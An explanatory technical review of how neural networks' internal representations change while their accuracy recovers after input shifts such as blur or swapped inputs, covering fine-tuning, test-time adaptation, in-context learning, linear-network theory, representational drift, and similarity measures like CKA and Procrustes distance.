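# How internal representations in neural networks change while outputs recover after a shift in input distribution

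## The question: what recovers when a network adapts to altered inputs

A neural network learns a task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, and it works best on inputs like those in its training data. If the photographs given to an image classifier become blurred, it makes more mistakes, even when a person could still recognise everything in them. Engineers have several ways to recover the lost accuracy, and these often work, at least partly. However, the recovered accuracy doesn't show how the network now processes the images. It may process a blurred cat the way it used to process a sharp one, or it may process the two differently and have learned to reach the right answer for both.

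The familiar form of this question is about people who wear goggles that turn their view upside down. Once they have learned to get around, does the world look upright to them again, or have they learned to act on an inverted view?

### Layers, activity and readout

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each point, and returns a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "dog". The label with the highest score is its answer. The network computes these scores in stages called layers, each of which works on the numbers from the layer before. Each unit in a layer multiplies its incoming numbers by a set of weights, adds the results and usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct labels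 and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. After training, the weights normally stay the same for every photograph, while the numbers the units produce, called the network's activity, differ from one photograph to the next.

An input's representation at a given layer is the pattern of activity it produces there, and the readout is the later computation that turns this representation into an output. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) divides a classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers (768 in one common model), and a single last layer, which turns the list into class scores. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) allows the division at any layer. A change in the middle layers therefore belongs to the readout if the division comes before them and to the representation if it comes after them, so a claim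 that a network's representation has recovered means little unless it names the layer.

### Input shifts and label changes

An input shift changes the inputs a network receives but not the correct answer for each underlying item. Noisy photographs are the standard example, since the correct label for a grainy picture of a cat is still "cat". *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark made by corrupting photographs from the large ImageNet collection.

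When Shu blurred the test photographs for a classifier of pets, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, found that blur and occlusion could also push current open models that take both images and text down to the level of guessing on multiple-choice questions. How bad an image looks to a person is a poor predictor of how much a model's performance drops. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, averaged the results of nine such models on one set of questions about images. Heavy darkening lowered the average score by 1.6 percentage points, a mild blur like that of frosted glass by 8.1, and flipping the image top to bottom, which destroys no information, by 10.3.

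Changing the labels poses a different problem from changing the inputs. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests a label change on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes numbered 0 to 9. The pictures stayed the same, but each label *y* was replaced by 9 − *y*, so class 0 became class 9. Accuracy dropped to zero. The network still represented the pictures as well as before, and swapping the names on its outputs would have restored its accuracy. The paper models an input shift as *x*′ = *Ax*, where *A* is a fixed, reversible transformation and the answer *y* is unchanged. It models a label change as *y*′ = *ty*, a multiple of the old answer, with *x* unchanged.

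The input shift is closely related to what machine learning calls covariate shift. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), while the probability of each label given the input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Upside-down images can change *p*(*y*|*x*) as well. If a digit reader's camera is mounted upside down, a handwritten 6 produces an image that used to mean 9, so the right label for that image has changed, although the digit on the paper has not. A definition based on the underlying item, here the digit on the paper, also covers this case, which is the one most like the goggles.

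### Three ways of adapting

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on new data, usually with labels or, for a language model, with target text. Lee and colleagues took a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images that classified 52.6% of corrupted images correctly. After they fine-tuned all its weights on a small labelled set of corrupted images, it classified 79.9% of new corrupted images correctly. Fine-tuning can in principle alter every layer, so it allows almost any change to the internal representations. Freezing some layers narrows the possibilities, and in this case accuracy was almost three percentage points higher when only the first block of layers was free to change.

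Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed network using the unlabelled inputs it receives. As Liang and colleagues describe it, this requires the trained network but not the original training data. The adjustment may use a whole collection of test inputs, a single small batch, or a stream that passes once. Some methods treat the network's own best guesses as provisional labels, while others push its predictions towards greater confidence. NEO, the method of Murphy and colleagues, is simpler than either. It keeps a running average of the representations of incoming images and subtracts that average from each representation before passing it to the last layer. After a single batch of 64 images, this raised the accuracy of a standard classifier on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%, a real gain, though far from a full recovery.

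The remaining method does not change the weights. A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning, and it can learn to handle altered inputs the same way. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced many of the words in product reviews according to a fixed scheme, so that "love", for example, became "today" wherever it occurred. Each review kept its correct label, positive or negative. Llama 3.1 8B classified 67.8% of the altered reviews correctly with five examples in the prompt and 82.6% with fifty.

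Deciphering does not account for all of that rise. Fang and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the same words with random ones, different each time, so there was no scheme to learn. Accuracy still rose, from 63.1% to 72.5%. More examples evidently help with the task in general, for instance through the words that the cipher left intact. The evidence that the model uses the cipher is the gap between the two conditions, which grew from 4.7 points to 10.1. *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts* (2024) is an early attempt to use well-chosen examples in this way for models that take both images and text.

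### Three possible outcomes inside

A network's outputs can recover through different internal changes. For example, a toy network might represent a photograph as two numbers. Its readout subtracts the second number from the first and outputs "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A clean photograph of a cat produces (3, 1), which gives a score of 2 and the correct output. Noise changes the representation to (1, 3), so the score falls to −2 and the network outputs "dog". At least three different repairs would bring the score back to 2.

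| State of the network | Representation of the noisy cat | Readout | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | (1, 3) | first − second | −2 |
| Restored representation | (3, 1) | first − second | 2 |
| Changed readout | (1, 3) | second − first | 2 |
| Reorganised representation | (2, 2) | twice the first − second | 2 |

If the representation is restored, the altered input produces the same activity that the original input produced before the shift, and the old readout works without changing. If only the readout changes, the activity stays altered and the later layers learn to use it. If the representation is reorganised, the activity differs from both the activity before the shift and the activity just after it, and the readout changes to match.

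Accuracy cannot distinguish the three networks, because it depends only on the last column. Testing on more photographs of the same kind would not help if the networks gave the same answer to each one. The problem is not limited to tiny examples. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved for a simple class of networks that the same overall function can arise from different internal representations, and that the same representations can support different functions. The same problem arises in research on prompts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 language models on prompts where copying a nearby example and following the rule led to different answers. About a third of the models favored copying, which could not be detected from prompts where the two answers agree.

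A real network may not fit a single row of the table. Murphy and colleagues compared the representations of very noisy photographs with those of the clean originals by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The average was −0.44 before NEO's correction and 0.49 after it, so the representations moved much of the way back while the readout stayed the same. When a network adapts within a prompt, the readout of a given word can change even though the weights of the later layers are fixed, because what those layers compute also depends on the examples in the prompt.

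### Why the difference matters

One practical reason is that networks usually serve more than one purpose. The toy network could have a second readout that uses the same two numbers to judge whether the photograph was taken indoors. This readout would recover without any training of its own if adaptation to noise had restored the representation, but it would stay as wrong as before if only the cat-and-dog readout had changed. Murphy and colleagues saw a similarly broad benefit when adapting with NEO on noisy images from one class improved accuracy on the other 999. Models are less able to reuse what they have only met in a prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that open models could encode new meanings defined in the prompt but still struggled to use them in a further task.

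Adapting to altered inputs can also harm performance on the original ones. If the early layers of the toy network have learned to swap its two numbers, it classifies noisy cats correctly but labels clean cats as dogs. Reversing the readout does the same damage. Whether a larger network can avoid this depends partly on which layers change. Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, point out that changes to early layers alter representations that many later computations share, whereas changes to upper layers alter how existing representations are read out. Early changes are not necessarily more harmful, however. In the simplified networks they analyse, the bottom layer alone can learn an input that has nothing in common with the old ones but calls for a familiar kind of answer, without harming performance on the old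 inputs. This result does not cover noisy photographs, which still have a great deal in common with clean ones.

Finally, some tools for overseeing AI systems read a model's internal activity directly. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on that activity to detect, for example, a harmful request. If a later update changes how the model represents such requests, the probe may no longer match the representation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied old probes to retrained versions of four language models. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes still distinguished the two about as well as before. In contrast, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes became clearly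 less reliable after small rounds of fine-tuning on when to refuse requests. Neither study involves an input shift, but both concern the same risk, that a model's internal activity changes after a tool has been fitted to it.

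## Theory: correct outputs do not fix the internal representation

The cat-and-dog example left out the layer that produces the two internal numbers. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output includes that layer, so it shows which weights each kind of repair changes. Its task here is to compute 2*a* + *b* from the inputs *a* and *b*. The hidden units copy the inputs, so the input (3, 1) produces the hidden activity (3, 1). The readout doubles the first number and adds the second, giving the correct answer, 7.

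Now suppose someone swaps the two input wires. The same item reaches the network as (1, 3), the hidden units copy those values, and the output falls to 5. The correct answer is still 7, so this is an input shift. The table shows three repairs. Each hidden unit multiplies the two inputs by its pair of first-layer weights and adds the results.

| State of the network | First-layer weights | Hidden activity | Readout | Output |
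|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 7 |
| After the swap | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Restored representation | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 7 |
| Changed readout | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | 7 |
| Reorganised representation | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (2, −1) | 7 |

The reorganised network undoes the swap and then adds the second hidden number to the first, which turns (3, 1) into (4, 1). This operation is a shear, with matrix *Q* = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. The new readout compensates for the shear by computing 2 × 4 − 1 = 7.

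The three repaired networks give the same output for every possible input, because each adds the first number it receives to twice the second. They would therefore also make the same errors if someone put the wires back, so this aftereffect would show that a network had changed, but not how. An older readout that takes the first hidden number as *a* would distinguish them, since it would now give 3 in the restored network, 1 in the one with the changed readout and 4 in the reorganised one.

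The example follows a general rule. Let *W*₁ be the first-layer weights and *W*₂ the readout, so that the output for an input *x* is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because *Q*⁻¹ cancels *Q*. If an input shift turns *x* into *Ax*, the first layer *QW*₁*A*⁻¹ and the readout *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ together produce the original outputs from the shifted inputs. Setting *Q* to the identity restores the original representation. In the example, setting *Q* to the swap leaves the first layer as it was and changes only the readout. These are two of a continuous range of repairs that all produce the same outputs.

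Some choices of *Q* change the hidden activity without changing the old readout's output. For instance, first-layer weights of (0, 0.5) and (1, 1) produce the activity (1.5, 4), and the old readout (2, 1) still gives 7. So even if the old readout works again, the whole representation may not have returned.

### The full set of solutions

Braun and colleagues worked out every optimal solution for two-layer linear networks, whose units only multiply and add. They assume that training minimises the squared error and that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. They make no assumption about the training data or method, because they describe which weights are optimal rather than how a network reaches them.

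The substitution with *Q* does not produce all of these solutions, because it can't change how much independent information the hidden layer carries. After the swap, for example, one hidden unit could compute the answer 7 while the other stayed at zero. The complete formula divides the inputs into a part that affects the answer, a part that varies without affecting it, and a part that never occurs in the training data. The hidden layer can carry the irrelevant part as long as the readout cancels it, and the weights on the part that never occurs can take any value.

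How much information a hidden layer keeps affects which repairs are possible later. Suppose that before the swap the hidden layer had kept only the sum 2*a* + *b*. The correct answers for (3, 1) and (1, 2) are 7 and 4. After the swap these items arrive as (1, 3) and (2, 1), and the old first layer turns both into 5. No new readout can separate them, so the first layer has to change. A new readout alone could repair the network that copied both inputs, even though both networks were perfectly accurate before the shift.

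Trained image classifiers can also differ in ways that don't show up in their accuracy. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, trained several copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal features. Combining the features of four copies raised accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.6% to 78.2%, but on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, from 37.9% to 46.6%. Size explains only part of the iNaturalist gain, since four such networks trained jointly as one reached 41.9%. The copies had evidently learned different features, and these differences mattered much more on the new data. This is only indirect evidence about input shifts, because iNaturalist is a new task rather than an altered version of the old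 one.

Braun and colleagues also asked how much the hidden activity can vary while the network stays optimal. They described each representation by a table of similarities between inputs, where the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their hidden activity. They called a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine this table, and task-agnostic if the table also depends on the particular weights. Task-agnostic representations can look like almost anything. In one demonstration, a network correctly placed 16 items in a hierarchy of categories while its hidden activity, plotted as a grid with a row for each unit and a column for each item, formed a picture of an elephant.

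Two smaller families of solutions are task-specific. One minimises the combined size of the hidden activity and the readout weights, and the other minimises the combined size of all the weights. Even within these families, the activity of individual units can differ between solutions, because rotating the whole representation leaves every similarity in the table unchanged.

### Which kinds of robustness constrain the representation

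Braun and colleagues proved that most of the properties that make a two-layer linear network good, such as coping with noise and generalising well, do not require it to represent its task in a particular way.

Random noise in the inputs raises the expected error by an amount that depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁. The three repaired networks in the table have the same product, (1, 2), so noise raises their expected error equally. Low error on new data doesn't determine the internal representation either, because that error depends on how the product maps inputs that the training data never covered, and many different pairs of layers have the same product.

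Robustness to noise in the weights, however, does constrain the representation. Noise in a readout weight changes the output more when the hidden activity it multiplies is large, and noise in a first-layer weight changes the output more when the readout weights after it are large. If the noise is suitably scaled, the error it adds is proportional to ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖², where *X* contains all the training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries. The solutions that minimise this sum are task-specific.

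In the swapped-input example, if the two inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the sum is effectively the total of all the squared weights. This total is 8 for the reorganised network and 7 for both the restored network and the one with the changed readout. The minimum is about 4.5, for a network whose hidden layer keeps only the answer. Robustness therefore counts against the shear in the reorganised network but doesn't distinguish between the other two repairs, because swapping two numbers preserves all lengths and angles.

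The formulas imply that, in the solutions most robust to weight noise, the similarity table depends on the targets and on which training examples the inputs can distinguish. A reversible linear change to the inputs alters neither, so a network that started at such a solution, adapted to the change and became as robust as possible again would recover its old similarity table. Its individual units could still respond quite differently, and a readout fitted before the change could still fail.

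For nonlinear networks, the evidence comes from simulations. Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network had 1,024 hidden units that set negative values to zero, as is common in practice. They then reshaped the hidden activity for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image, though the procedure did not preserve the exact scores behind those predictions.

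They also made changes that preserved the scores exactly. For example, they duplicated each hidden unit and halved the outgoing weights, or multiplied a unit's incoming weights by a constant and divided its outgoing weights by the same constant. Without noise, none of these changes raised the error on test images. Noise in the weights harmed the altered networks more than the originals, as the linear theory predicts. The effect was smaller for duplicated units because their errors partly averaged out. Noise in the inputs mattered only when the researchers had altered weights on input patterns that never occurred in training.

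These simulations show that nonlinear networks can have this freedom too. They don't establish how much of it a modern image classifier or language model has, because fully describing the solutions is intractable even for general two-layer nonlinear networks.

### Input shifts that a network can undo exactly

Some input shifts have an exact inverse, and the network's architecture determines which layers can apply it. In a fully connected first layer, every unit receives every pixel. If the same permutation *P* turns every image *x* into *Px*, replacing the layer's weights *W*₁ with *W*₁*P*⁻¹ makes it compute *W*₁*P*⁻¹*Px* = *W*₁*x*, as it did before the shift, and no later layer needs to change.

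The same method works for any reversible linear change and for photographic negatives, where each pixel value *x* between 0 and 1 becomes 1 − *x*. For negatives, the repair reverses the sign of every first-layer weight and adds the sum of each unit's old weights to its bias, the constant added to its weighted inputs. Random noise and occlusion have no exact inverse, because the altered image doesn't determine the original. The discussion of retraining experiments below covers Lee and colleagues' theorem about tuning only the first layer.

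**Convolutional networks.** A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image and records the response at each position. A kernel with the values 1, 0 and −1 from top to bottom responds where a bright area lies above a dark one. If the photographs are upside down, the kernel must become −1, 0 and 1 to respond to the same edge. Writing *F* for the vertical flip, *k* for a kernel and ∗ for the sliding operation, the rule is

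(*Fk*) ∗ (*Fx*) = *F*(*k* ∗ *x*).

Flipping the first layer's kernels therefore gives the right responses in upside-down positions. The first layer can't turn this map of responses the right way up, because each of its units receives only a small patch of the image and no input from the opposite edge. A kernel in the next layer that previously detected a roof above a wall now receives the wall above the roof, so it needs flipping too. The same applies to every later layer whose kernels cover more than one row.

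Flipping all the kernels repairs the network exactly, as long as it pads and shrinks its maps the same way at the top and bottom edges. Many classifiers average each map over all positions before the last layer. This average doesn't depend on which way up the map is, so the representation is fully restored from that point on. Earlier layers have the same activity as before the shift, but upside down. Comparing their maps position by position would show a large change, but flipping the maps first would remove it entirely.

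A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds another list that marks its position. The later layers combine information across patches, but apart from these position markers they don't depend on the order of the patches. If a fixed rule rearranges the patches, moving each marker along with its patch gives the later layers the same set of lists as before. This assumes the model learns a separate marker for each position.

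A vertical flip rearranges the patches and turns each one upside down. Compensating for the upside-down patches requires reordering the weights that turn pixels into the initial lists, as in a fully connected layer. Upside-down photographs therefore require changes throughout a convolutional network but only at the input of a vision transformer.

**Language models.** A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in an embedding table. If a fixed one-to-one code replaces every token with another, moving each row of the table to the replacement token's position gives all the later layers the same inputs as before. If the model must also write in the code, the rows of weights that score each possible next token need the same reordering. Some models use a single table for both purposes, so one reordering is enough.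 A prompt can't reorder a table, so when a code appears only in the prompt, as in the experiments of Fang and colleagues, the later layers must handle it.

These constructions prove that exact restoration is possible, not that training will reach it. Weights in the middle of the network can also change without changing the outputs. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists several such changes. One involves attention, the operation that sets how strongly each token or patch in a transformer draws on the others. Attention compares two sets of internal numbers, called queries and keys, and the right pair of opposite changes to their weights leaves every comparison the same. A transformer could therefore recover its old behaviour exactly and still have different queries and keys.

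### How training noise changes a representation

A network's representation can change while its performance stays the same, even without an input shift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "representational drift" for changes that accumulate over time rather than reversing. Under this definition, the period when accuracy recovers after a shift counts as learning, but the representation can still drift after accuracy levels off.

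Noise in training is one cause of changes in the internal representation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, computes each update to the weights from one example or a small batch, so the weights keep moving slightly even when the average error has stopped falling. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed this in a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. Many settings of the weights work equally well. Later updates correct movements that raise the error, but nothing corrects movements among the equally good settings, so these add up to a random walk.

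The network in this analysis also has weight decay, a common penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The penalty limits the matrix *Q* to rotations and reflections, so drift turns the whole representation but leaves the similarities between inputs the same on average. For *n* uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, the rate of drift per training step is

*η*³*γ*⁴(*n* − 1)(*n* + 2) / 16(1 − *γ*),

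where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and *γ* is the strength of the weight decay. The rate depends on the cube of the learning rate because an update has no component along the valley floor until earlier noise has pushed the network slightly up a wall. Halving the learning rate therefore makes drift eight times slower. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found that inputs which appear often drift more slowly than rare ones.

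Input variation that is irrelevant to the task speeds up drift. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, derived this effect for several kinds of linear network. In the supervised network, the drift rate is proportional to *k* + 2 + (*n* − *k*)*λ*/2, where *k* of the *n* input dimensions are relevant to the task and have variance 1, and the rest have variance *λ*. With 10 relevant dimensions and 90 irrelevant ones with variance 0.1, drift is about 38% faster than without the irrelevant variation.

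Pashakhanloo also simulated a nonlinear network that learned to report a position on a ring. Long after the network had learned the task, its hidden units kept changing which positions they responded to, while the similarities between the hidden representations of different positions stayed stable. Such drift can make a fixed readout unreliable. In a simulation by Braun and colleagues, the weights wandered randomly among optimal solutions, and a linear decoder trained on the initial hidden activity soon became inaccurate, though the network's outputs had not changed.

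Drift complicates any comparison of a network before and after adaptation, because some of any change in how it represents the test items may be unrelated to the input shift. A fair experiment needs a second copy of the network that trains for the same number of steps on unaltered inputs. The fine-tuning studies discussed later address how much the representations of language models change.

### Which solution does training reach?

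The set of possible solutions doesn't determine which one a trained network will reach after its inputs change, but the swapped-input example is small enough to calculate the answer. Suppose both layers can change, the updates are very small and noiseless, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. Starting from the weights before the swap, training ends with a hidden activity of about (1.6, 3.3) and a readout of about (1.9, 1.2). The representation has been reorganised, and is now much closer to the altered activity (1, 3) than to the original (3, 1).

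Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that noiseless training of this kind never changes the difference *W*₂ᵀ*W*₂ − *W*₁*W*₁ᵀ (ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places), so the network retains a trace of its starting point. A network with only a changed readout has a different value of this difference from the network before the swap, so training both layers can't produce it. The restored network has the same value as the network before the swap, but so do other solutions, including the one that training reaches.

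*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) concludes that the noise in SGD eventually erases this dependence on the initial weights, whereas gradient descent without noise remains strongly dependent on them. For deep linear networks, Ziyin and Chuang prove that if two networks learn the same task from inputs that differ by a reversible linear transformation, the solutions SGD favours have the same representation in both, up to rotation and scale. Applied to such a shift in inputs, the theorem implies that long enough retraining would restore the old pattern of similarities. Ziyin and colleagues observed the predicted match in two linear networks trained on randomly transformed MNIST images.

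There are several reasons not to expect this match from ordinary fine-tuning. The theorem describes where training ends up, and fine-tuning may be too short to get there. The theorem also requires that the noise in the correct answers be unrelated to the inputs. Ziyin and Chuang show that weight decay can break the match for some shifts. In a two-layer network, the formulas of Braun and colleagues imply that weight decay does not break it under swaps, flips and permutations, because the solutions with the smallest weights have the same similarities before and after the shift. Extending the theorem to nonlinear networks is an open problem. Ziyin and Chuang note that the alignment between real models is only about 0.2, where the theorem predicts 1.

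*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) derives exact formulas for how the outputs and hidden similarities of a two-layer linear network change throughout training from a given start. It distinguishes a lazy regime, in which the representation barely moves, from a rich one, in which it changes to suit the task. Which regime occurs depends on both the overall size of the initial weights and how much their size differs between the layers. This bears on whether a network adapts through its readout or its representation. The formulas apply only when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the layers are balanced in a particular way, and the hidden layer is exactly as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. The swapped-input network does not meet these conditions, because it has two hidden units and only one output.

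*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses pretraining and fine-tuning together. It finds that smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let a network reuse its old features and refine them. The same settings also affected how well larger image classifiers and small transformers generalised. The exact theory covers only diagonal networks, in which each pathway through the hidden layer receives a single input. Such a hidden layer can't undo even a simple swap of inputs, so the theory can't predict when training would restore a representation. The analysis also resets the readout weights before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning doesn't start from the full pretrained network.

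The theory of fine-tuning is still at an early stage. According to *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), even the basic question of when a pretrained initialization lets fine-tuning learn from less data is poorly understood. None of these results predicts which internal changes will restore the outputs of a pretrained image classifier or language model after its inputs change.

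## How internal change is measured and what each measure misses

Researchers can't tell from theory alone which internal changes restore a network's outputs, so they have to compare its activity before and after it adapts. They can do this in two ways, each suited to a different question.

To test whether adaptation restored the representation, researchers compare the adapted network on altered inputs with the original network on the original inputs. To test whether adaptation changed the network, they give both networks the same inputs. The two comparisons can give opposite results. In the swapped-input example, the network with a restored representation again represents the item (3, 1) as (3, 1). But its first layer has changed, so if both networks receive the numbers (1, 3), the original represents them as (1, 3) and the restored network as (3, 1). In the network where only the readout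 changed, hidden activity matches the original's whenever both receive the same numbers, but it no longer matches what the same item produced before the swap.

If fine-tuning on blurred photographs hardly changes a layer's response to them, any disturbance the blur caused in that layer is still there, and the later layers must have learned to compensate for it. Such a small change therefore doesn't show that the old representation is back.

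### Matched inputs and baselines

Testing whether a network has restored its representations of individual inputs requires matched pairs, such as the same photograph with and without blur. Benchmarks like ImageNet-C supply these pairs, but when a hospital replaces its scanner, there may be no patient whom both machines have scanned. Researchers can still compare the network's average activity on the two sets of scans, but equal averages don't show that the network represents any single new scan as it would have represented the old machine's scan of the same patient.

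Activity on altered text can also be harder to compare with activity on the original, because the altered text may split into a different number of tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) had the same problem in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, where they had to align tokens before comparing the activity of language models that split text differently.

A similarity score also needs baselines. The unadapted network on altered inputs shows how much damage the shift did. The control copy, which trains on unaltered inputs, shows how much the representations drift without the shift. A second network trained from another random seed shows how far two equally good solutions can differ, possibly by a lot. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), a study of neural representations across subjects, attributes 57–69% of the variance in its representational measures to the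 seed.

A network trained from a second random seed is a fair baseline only for measures that ignore which unit does what, because there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to use the same unit for the same purpose. An adapted network starts from the original's weights, so it makes sense to compare it with the original unit by unit.

### Distances and similarity scores

Four simple items are enough to test the measures on the three repairs. The table shows the hidden activity each item produces after the swap. The restored network's activity is the same as the original network's before the swap.

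| Item (*a*, *b*) | Restored representation | Changed readout | Reorganised representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The most direct measure is the sum of squared differences between the old and new activity. It is 0 for the restored network, 8 for the one with the changed readout and 2 for the reorganised one. The unadapted network also scores 8, because changing the readout leaves the hidden activity as it was after the shift.

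**Distance after the best rotation.** The orthogonal Procrustes distance first rotates or reflects one set of activity to bring it as close as possible to the other. Let *A* and *B* hold the activity of the two networks, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, give the distance as

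‖*A*‖² + ‖*B*‖² − 2‖*B*ᵀ*A*‖\*,

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. For the reorganised network this is 4 + 6 − 4√5, or about 1.06. For both of the others it is 0. Swapping two numbers is a reflection, so the measure undoes exactly the change that stopped the old readout from working.

**Linear CKA.** Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare networks. It measures how well two tables of similarities between items agree, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignores rotation and overall scale. Its linear version is

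CKA(*A*, *B*) = ‖*B*ᵀ*A*‖² / (‖*A*ᵀ*A*‖ ‖*B*ᵀ*B*‖).

For the network with the changed readout, *B*ᵀ*A* is [[0, 2], [2, 0]], whose squared entries add up to 8. *A*ᵀ*A* and *B*ᵀ*B* are both [[2, 0], [0, 2]], with size √8, so the score is 8/(√8 × √8) = 1. For the reorganised network, *B*ᵀ*A* is [[2, 2], [0, 2]], whose squared entries add up to 12, and *B*ᵀ*B* is [[4, 2], [2, 2]], with size √28. The score is 12/(√8 × √28) = 3/√14, or about 0.80.

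CKA therefore can't distinguish a restored representation from one that only a new readout can use. A higher CKA also doesn't mean that the old readout works better. The old readout's output correlates with the correct answer at 0.80 in the network with the changed readout, where CKA is perfect, and at 0.87 in the reorganised one. According to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), many similarity scores in effect compare the best linear readouts for each representation. The network's actual readout may not be among them.

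### How reliable are the scores?

CKA scores are biased upward by an amount that depends on the numbers of items and units. With *n* items and *d* units in each network, two sets of unrelated noise have an expected score of roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). A test with 1,000 images on a layer of 768 units would give about 0.43 for representations with nothing in common. Correlations between the units of real networks usually lower this figure but don't remove the bias. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds that CKA can greatly overestimate similarity when there are few samples and many dimensions, and uses a debiased version of the formula.

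Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the items in one network many times, so that the pairs no longer match, and find the threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score *s* becomes (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*. With a threshold of 0.45, for example, a score of 0.70 becomes about 0.45. If a study reports the best match among all pairs of layers, the correction has to repeat that search on each shuffle, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

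The correction can change a conclusion. Earlier work had found that the representations of image and language models grow more alike as the models improve. In Gröger and colleagues' data, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, and the correlation for the Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score based only on which items are each other's nearest neighbours.

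Shuffling only estimates the similarity expected by chance, and a fine-tuned network will almost always resemble the original network more than that. A more useful baseline is how closely a copy that was never exposed to the shift resembles the original.

The measured size of a difference also may not match its importance. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) cites evidence that outliers and small transformations can affect CKA too strongly. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA did not track errors on unfamiliar inputs well, perhaps because it responds too little to moderate differences. The Procrustes distance did consistently well in those tests.

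Balogh and Jelasity ranked the measures differently using another test. They trained ten copies of an image classifier, ResNet-18, from different seeds and checked whether each layer's closest match in another copy was the corresponding layer. It was 96% of the time with CKA and 19% with the Procrustes distance. On a small vision transformer, the rates were only 35% and 18%. Evidently no score is best for every purpose. Doing well on this test is also weak evidence that a score will detect whether an old readout still works, because measures do well by ignoring differences that matter to the readout.

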